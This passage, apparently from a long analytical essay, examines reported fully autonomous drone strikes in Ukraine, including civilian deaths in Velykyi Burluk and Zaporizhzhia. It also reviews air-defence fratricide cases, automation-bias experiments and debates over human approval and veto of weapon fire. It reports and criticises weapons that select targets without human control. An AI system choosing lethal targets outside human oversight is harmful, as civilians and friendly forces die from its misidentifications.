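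The computer alone does not prove this, because a drone can use the same chip to navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images. The early V2Us also carried a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so an operator could fly them by hand.

CSIS reports that the drones Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of contact. This is much better evidence, because nobody could have steered them after launch. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. It says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that finds objects in pictures and sorts them into categories. (The same report says that the drone recognises things by shape, contrast and motion "rather than semantic classification", which fits badly with YOLOv5, since putting labels on objects is what the program is for.)

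Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who works closely with the military, described an earlier V2U attack, in May 2025, in the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. He said that seven V2Us formed a circle and then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. The drones apparently recognised one another by colours painted on their wings. He thought they had come across the crowd and selected it as a target.

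CSIS treats the May attack on the market as a group of drones choosing its own targets. But CSIS also reports that V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator could have seen the market on video and chosen it. An observer on the ground could see the drones circle and dive but not who or what had ordered them to. Long War Journal is more careful and says that if the drones did choose the targets, the attack could mean that the software can't reliably tell military targets from civilian ones, or that Russia programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets.

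The first of these is a weakness regardless of what happened in Velykyi Burluk. Calibre Defence points out that howitzers and armoured vehicles are easy to recognise because little else looks like them, but both armies also use civilian vehicles to get to and from the front. A drone would have to see who gets into a van to tell whether soldiers or civilians are using it.

Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day. The estimate predates the V2Us without modems, and nobody has published a comparable count for those. If Russia kept up that rate and the later V2Us all lacked modems, autonomous attacks would no longer be rare.

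### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Kramer's (2026) original investigation in the New York Times relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence.

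The drones were Molniyas, with cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images and code. They said they could tell from the code which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. According to their reconstruction, someone programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and pick out a propane tank there by itself.

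A missing antenna is far stronger evidence than a missing radio signal, because it makes control from the ground very unlikely. But a drone that flies to fixed coordinates also needs no antenna, so the claim that software chose the target depends mainly on the code. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones with the same computer. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and outsiders have not been able to examine that drone's software.

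Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, it is debatable whether this was an autonomous weapon. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, as some cruise missiles do. If the target was a tank, the software selected it. The Pentagon's definition doesn't specify how small a "target" has to be. It would help to know whether the drone would have attacked a similar tank it passed on the way.

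The drone also never reached a tank. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the petrol station, and Kramer writes that it hit a wall and exploded. The three people therefore died because the software steered badly and because someone had sent armed drones to a petrol station in a city, not because the software had targeted them. The decision to send the drones there put civilians at risk whichever tank the drone selected, and a pilot with a perfect video link could also have carried it out.

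### Who was first, and how common this is now

Ukraine may have used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers as early as about mid-2024. According to a report that emerged in June 2026, its forces tested drones in a "Terminator mode" near the eastern town of Chasiv Yar and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware (2026) puts the number of drones at ten and quotes a Ukrainian drone maker named Kokhanovskyy, who said that "everything it sees will be killed" and that there was no connection and no video.

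If that is accurate, the drones could not have reported their own results, so the claim depends on another observer, such as a reconnaissance drone. The source is someone from the industry speaking two years later, but he was admitting to something many people would condemn, so boasting explains the claim less fully. A drone with these orders would also be more clearly autonomous than the one in Zaporizhzhia, because nobody had chosen a specific target for it.

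No outsider has confirmed either case by checking the drone, its software and the result. Together with the V2Us without modems, though, the two cases make it likely that software has chosen targets in some attacks. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, made the clearest official admission when he said that Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from those tests.

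Civilian deaths are documented. No clear case of these drones hitting their own side has emerged, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Unlike a Patriot battery, a drone of this kind can't query an aircraft's or vehicle's transponder, and soldiers on both sides drive similar cars. If a drone without a radio hit a friendly van, the strike would destroy most of the evidence, and the army that launched the drone would have little reason to announce the mistake.

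Terminal guidance, by contrast, has clearly spread. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year. In September 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Azhnyuk forecast that most frontline drones would have guidance like his within six to nine months. The Australian Army Research Centre put Ukraine's FPV drone production at 4.5 million a year at that time, so equipping a majority would take more than two million modules annually. UAS Vision reported that about 20 brigades had TFL-1, which is far short of that scale, but TFL-1 is only one of several products.

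More recent reports describe the same division of labour. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that both sides had so far used machine vision on a large scale only to follow a target that an operator had chosen. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years. The Ukrainian news agency УНН also reported, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), that the technology could not yet fully replace an operator. But President Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

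## What operators do when their veto lasts seconds

Hardly any recorded misengagements happened because an operator ran out of time to veto. Of the eight in the table, four followed an explicit approval and a fifth probably did. In the other three, the weapon was already free to fire or the operator released it without realising.

| Case | Time to decide | Approval or veto | What the operator knew or believed | What the operator did |
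|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds, much of it taken up by a gunfight | Approval | Believed that a descending F-14 was ignoring radio warnings | Held fire at 20 miles, then approved two missiles about two minutes later |
| El Paso, 1989 | Almost none once the gun found the falling drone | Probably a veto | Knew it was an exercise | By the usual account, left the gun free to fire again |
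| Jarrett, 1991 | Almost none once the gun found the chaff | Veto | The Missouri was two or three miles away | Left the gun in automatic mode |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Unpublished, but nobody was attacking the ship | Approval | A friendly jet was towing the target | Ordered the crew to fire without confirming where the jet was |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About a minute, or under 10 seconds by Hawley's account | Probably approval | The screen showed an anti-radiation missile, and the IFF query got no reply | Fired |
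| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | About 10 seconds to destroy the missiles after launch | In effect a veto | Two batteries had reported a missile | Ordered the launchers to ready, which released two missiles |
| Tor and Flight 752, 2020 | 43 seconds before the first launch, and probably more if he had waited | Approval | The target seemed to come from the south-west, and his superiors did not answer | Fired, against the rules |
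| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unpublished, perhaps 12 seconds to a minute | Approval | Believed that the jets had landed and the targets were cruise missiles | Approved shots at two jets but did not fire at a third |

The clearest case is the Patriot launch at Lieutenant White's jet, after which the tactical director had only seconds to veto the engagement. The crews of the Jarrett and probably the El Paso had almost no chance to object once they left their guns free to fire.

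The known times for the approved shots are mostly longer, from 43 seconds on the Tor to nearly four minutes on the Vincennes. More time alone would probably not have been enough, because the crews also needed a reason to doubt what they believed and rarely looked for one.

### How crews used the time

Crews tended to stick with their first identification, whatever its source. On Patriot the computer supplied it, the Tor's operator made his own, and on the Vincennes it came from a stray IFF reply that a person read out. Bode and Watts rightly treat the Vincennes as a case of too little trust in the machine, the opposite of Patriot, although they mistakenly write that the instruments showed the airliner descending, when they showed it climbing. Automation bias therefore explains the Patriot shootdowns much better than it explains the others.

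Some crews fired when they could still have learned more. The Tor's operator could probably have waited another 20 to 45 seconds, although an Iranian general claimed he had only ten to decide. The British board thought the Tornado's label would have changed if the Patriot crew had waited. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made that decision, according to a passage from Scharre's *Army of None* that Bode and Watts quote. Crews that think they are the target are tempted to fire early because they may die if they wait too long, whereas a mistaken shot kills someone else. Patriot training added to the temptation by teaching crews to engage early.

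Crews also asked questions that nobody answered. The Vincennes sent radio warnings, the Patriot crew sent an IFF query, and the Tor's operator tried to call his coordination centre. The first two crews took the silence as a sign of hostility. How much a missing IFF reply should count depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If hostile objects never reply and friendly ones fail to reply with probability $f$, then:

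$$\text{odds of hostile after silence}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1}{f}$$

If one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to reply to an IFF query, silence multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 50, but if one in five fails to reply, it multiplies them by only five. A crew that assumes the first rate when the second is true gives silence ten times too much weight. The Gettysburg's new watch team risked this mistake because nobody had told them their IFF was faulty. The Tor operator's unanswered call was different because a dead phone line is not evidence about the target.

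People with better information often mentioned it once or not at all. By Eyer's account, the Gettysburg operator who had received a valid friendly reply stayed silent. The officer on the Vincennes who suggested the aircraft might be commercial seems not to have pressed the point, although about three minutes passed before the ship fired.

Some crews held their fire, including the two Patriot batteries in Riggs's account. One had more time to check the data, and the other had just seen the system fail when it ignored 15 missile tracks. Nobody has explained why the Gettysburg did not fire at the third jet, so that case can't count as evidence of good judgement. Holding fire is not always right, either. If one of those 15 tracks had been real, the battery's distrust might have killed people, and the Stark's crew held their fire while two Exocets flew towards them.

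### Approval and veto when there is too little time

In theory, approval and veto can lead to the same decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) assumes that the operator combines the machine's classification with other information. A rational operator should need less evidence to fire on something the machine has classified as a target than on something it has classified as noise, by an amount that depends on how good the machine is. This holds under both approval and veto, as long as the operator decides in time.

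A small extension of the earlier formula for wrong shots, $E(1-c)$, shows what time pressure does. $E$ is still the number of friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, but the operator now reaches a judgement in time only with probability $r$, and $c$ is the chance that a timely judgement catches the error. Then:

$$\text{wrong shots under approval}=E\,r(1-c)$$

$$\text{wrong shots under a veto}=E(1-rc)$$

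The table's figures are for 100 wrong labels and 100 real missiles, assuming that an operator with enough time catches 80% of the wrong labels and never mistakes a real missile for a friend.

| Labels the operator judges in time | Wrong shots, approval | Wrong shots, veto | Missiles not fired at, approval | Missiles not fired at, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
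| 10% | 2 | 92 | 90 | 0 |

Subtracting one formula from the other leaves $E(1-r)$, so a veto adds one wrong shot for every wrong label the operator doesn't have time to judge. Approval lets through one real missile for every correct label the operator doesn't have time to judge. If the operator is equally likely to be late for wrong and correct labels, shortening the time makes both problems worse but doesn't favour either arrangement. The choice depends on the number of wrong labels per real missile and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby favours a veto, while conditions in Iraq in 2003 favoured approval.

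An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a similar pattern. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had each participant supervise four simulated drones that had to destroy a list of targets within a time limit. They compared four levels of computer help, at a slow and a fast pace of changes to the plan. At the highest level, called management by exception, the computer acted unless the operator objected. Participants did best on several measures at this level, but their drones also destroyed friendly targets more often.

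Drones waited for their operator mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. Slow responses and queues of other tasks caused less of the delay. If the same holds in a control room, a crew with a 30-second veto may lose much of that time before anyone looks at the right track.

The result supports the direction of the calculated effect but not its size, because participants were managing a schedule of planned attacks rather than identifying something flying at them, and their mistakes killed nobody.

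Time pressure also seems to make people rely more on automation. In an experiment on planning Tomahawk cruise missile strikes, described in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010), participants used the computer's help significantly more often when they were short of time, though their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. The experiment is weaker evidence about air defence, because a strike planner chooses when to ask for help, while a Patriot crew gets the computer's label without asking.

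### Following a machine's bad advice

The largest experiment on military identification, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then got a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the advice was correct.

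People changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those advised by the AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

The curve is real but shallow. It includes people who sensibly corrected a wrong answer on good advice, so it measures more than automation bias. Many participants were also close to guessing. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53%, where chance would give 50%. Someone who cannot identify an aircraft loses little by taking even bad advice.

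*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated Kahn and Horowitz's experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

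| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, estimated | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. Training may explain this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they did not assign who was trained. The cadets were also much better at the task, though the gap in following bad advice remained after an adjustment for practice scores. They took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar.

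The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate how often cadets rejected it. The design gave AI advice in four rounds out of nine, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice. If so, the experiment does not show that people distrust AI more often than they trust it too much.

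Both surveys probably understate how readily a real crew would accept a wrong label. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a Patriot crew sees the machine's label first. The surveys' AI was also wrong about half the time, while machines in service are nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that has watched hundreds of correct labels has less reason to check the next one. On the other hand, survey participants risk nothing by being careless. Trained crews also work as a team, which ought to help, though it did not help enough on the Vincennes or the Gettysburg.

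### Is human control already nominal?

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has made human control "meaningless" in practice. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated, of which 11 are close-in weapons, 11 defend a wider area and 6 intercept ballistic missiles. Where they could, they recorded how quickly each system can go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The reported time is about six seconds for several close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, and they question whether anyone could deliberate in that time.

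Bode and Watts argue that decades of upgrades moved one task after another from people to software, turning operators into monitors. A monitor has too little to do for hours and then too much at once, and may no longer understand how the system reaches its conclusions. In their view, armed forces kept using the systems despite these problems and so set a standard for how little human control is acceptable, though no government had argued for it in public. They point to a 1987 US law that lets ballistic missile defences fire only after an "affirmative human decision", a phrase they say nobody has defined.

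Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to loitering munitions and to decision-support software, which helps commanders find and choose targets. In all three cases people still authorise attacks, but she thinks the speed and complexity of the work undermine their control.

American policy gives some support to the claim about standards. The Pentagon exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from its special senior review without specifying how many seconds a supervisor needs. But some changes have increased human control. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US military stopped letting Patriot crews decide whether to fire and added a setting that blocks automatic launches. Bode and Watts themselves quote a manufacturer as saying that the infrared camera in an upgrade to Crotale, a French close-in system, lets an operator see whether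 an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

The six-second figure also measures the machine's speed, not the time a person has. In the decision-window formula, faster classification leaves the operator more time if the system waits for approval, and less only if it fires as soon as it can. None of the approved shots at the start of this section clearly involved a six-second decision. They better support the part of the argument about operators who didn't understand what their systems were showing them.

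### The replies

A veto may be the most control an operator can have when defending against a very fast missile. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that whether a weapon works better with a person approving each shot is a question of fact, and that approval may not improve ship defences against fast attacks. If so, insisting on approval for the sake of safety makes little sense.

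*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* also rejects a single rule for all weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control by default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. An exception would be acceptable only if people could still prevent failures, answer for what happened, and make the moral decisions. They consider Israel's Iron Dome and the German gun system MANTIS less of a problem than the Harpy loitering munition, because those two are meant to shoot at objects rather than people.

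This distinction is sensible, but it relies on the machine identifying the object correctly. The Patriot batteries were also defending against missiles when they killed Main, Williams and White. An exception for missile defence would be safer if it depended on how many friendly aircraft are nearby as well as on what the weapon is for.

Critics also point out that human judgement fails, and the record contains many examples. The Yugiri's gunnery officer mistook the towing aircraft for the target it was towing, without any prompting from a computer. Davidovic adds that if operators keep rejecting correct recommendations during testing, developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. She imagines a targeting system whose testers lose confidence whenever they see flashing lights in one corner of the screen. Once the developers remove the lights, the testers agree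 with the machine more often and make fewer mistakes, but it is less clear that their agreement is an independent check.

Removing a misleading distraction is ordinary good design, so the example doesn't show that such a check is worthless. Its worth depends on what else the developers remove from the display. They could test each display by deliberately feeding the system wrong labels and counting how many the operators catch. If they measured only how often operators agree with correct labels, a display that led operators to approve everything would score well.

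The most useful reply is that people can exercise control before the attack, when they choose the area, the mode and the kinds of target. Davidovic gives the example of Aegis, whose commander can let the system act alone against some threats and require approval for others. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a formal way to do this, modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would study the weapon in simulations, with fast events slowed down to give them time to think through each decision. They would then sign an "advance control directive" that authorises certain actions and makes them accountable for the results. Devitt leaves the actual limits to whoever writes each directive.

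Plans go out of date, however. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a later work with the same main title, addresses this with an imagined mission by an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander's order puts concealment ahead of speed and sets the conditions under which the commander wants to decide again. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the travel time.

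Crews in the earlier cases had made choices in advance, but often had no such condition for reconsidering them. Advance choices give a crew control only while the assumptions behind them hold. The Stark's crew left the gun in stand-by when the Mirage turned towards them, and the Gettysburg's crew fired without checking that the strike aircraft had all landed.

Operators who have only seconds to veto an attack also need preparation. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a weapon that strays beyond the targets a person first had in mind, while the enemy's weapon operates without restraint. Stopping the straying weapon may save people it should not attack but leave the operator's own side exposed. The operator can't weigh those risks in a few seconds, so the paper calls for guidelines on when to override.

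### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Tighter criteria have the clearest link to a known failure, because they might have kept Patriot from labelling the Tornado as a missile. They also require no action from the operator in the last minute. But Bode and Watts explain that a narrow profile can miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from an unusual angle. Tighter criteria would not have helped Flight 752, because the operator labelled the aircraft a missile himself, and they may not have helped White if the track was false and showed a missile's speed.

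Training on false alarms could plausibly help, but the evidence is indirect. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that crews should practise with a computer that is sometimes wrong. But Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge relied on the AI most, which is a reason to avoid a quick introductory course. None of these studies measured shots at friendly aircraft. The Army's 2006 test of Patriot came closer, but the unit that fired on friendly aircraft was poorly prepared, so the test provides little evidence of what good training could do. Hawley wanted more training but doubted that it would be enough.

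Displays that show uncertainty would help in more of the cases. A climb indicator might have stopped the false report on the Vincennes, and a warning that IFF was losing replies might have made the Gettysburg's crew hesitate. The experiments suggest that trained people would use such information. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had completed extensive testing and in 4.6% when its testing was unfinished. The rates for the comparable public sample were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

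More information can also make operators perform worse. In the drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, the worst results came from a display that predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. Participants tried to perfect the whole schedule when they needed to deal with the next few minutes, and became overwhelmed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found the best designs prompt people to check a recommendation for themselves, while overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. A plain "IFF unreliable" next to the track would probably help a crew with 30 seconds more than a graph of probabilities.

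While working on the Navy's control display for Tomahawk missiles, Cummings and Guerlain mapped the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it, and used the map to find steps that designers should not automate. For an air defence crew, comparing a track's label with its speed, height and IFF history might be one of those steps, provided the display puts all three in one place.

A default hold, under which nothing fires until someone approves, would probably have prevented the Jarrett's burst and the F/A-18 shootdown, but not the shots that crews approved by mistake. How much a hold reduces protection depends on the threat. The reduction is small against a slow target, because there is usually time for approval, at least when a long-range system detects the target early. Against a supersonic missile that appears at the horizon, waiting for approval may mean not firing at all.

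A commander could require approval to fire at anything slow enough to be a friendly aircraft and allow automatic fire only at faster objects. This would protect most returning jets from an automatic shot, but not from a false track that seems to move at a missile's speed. Slow missiles would also require approval, and a close-in gun has only a few seconds to engage even those.
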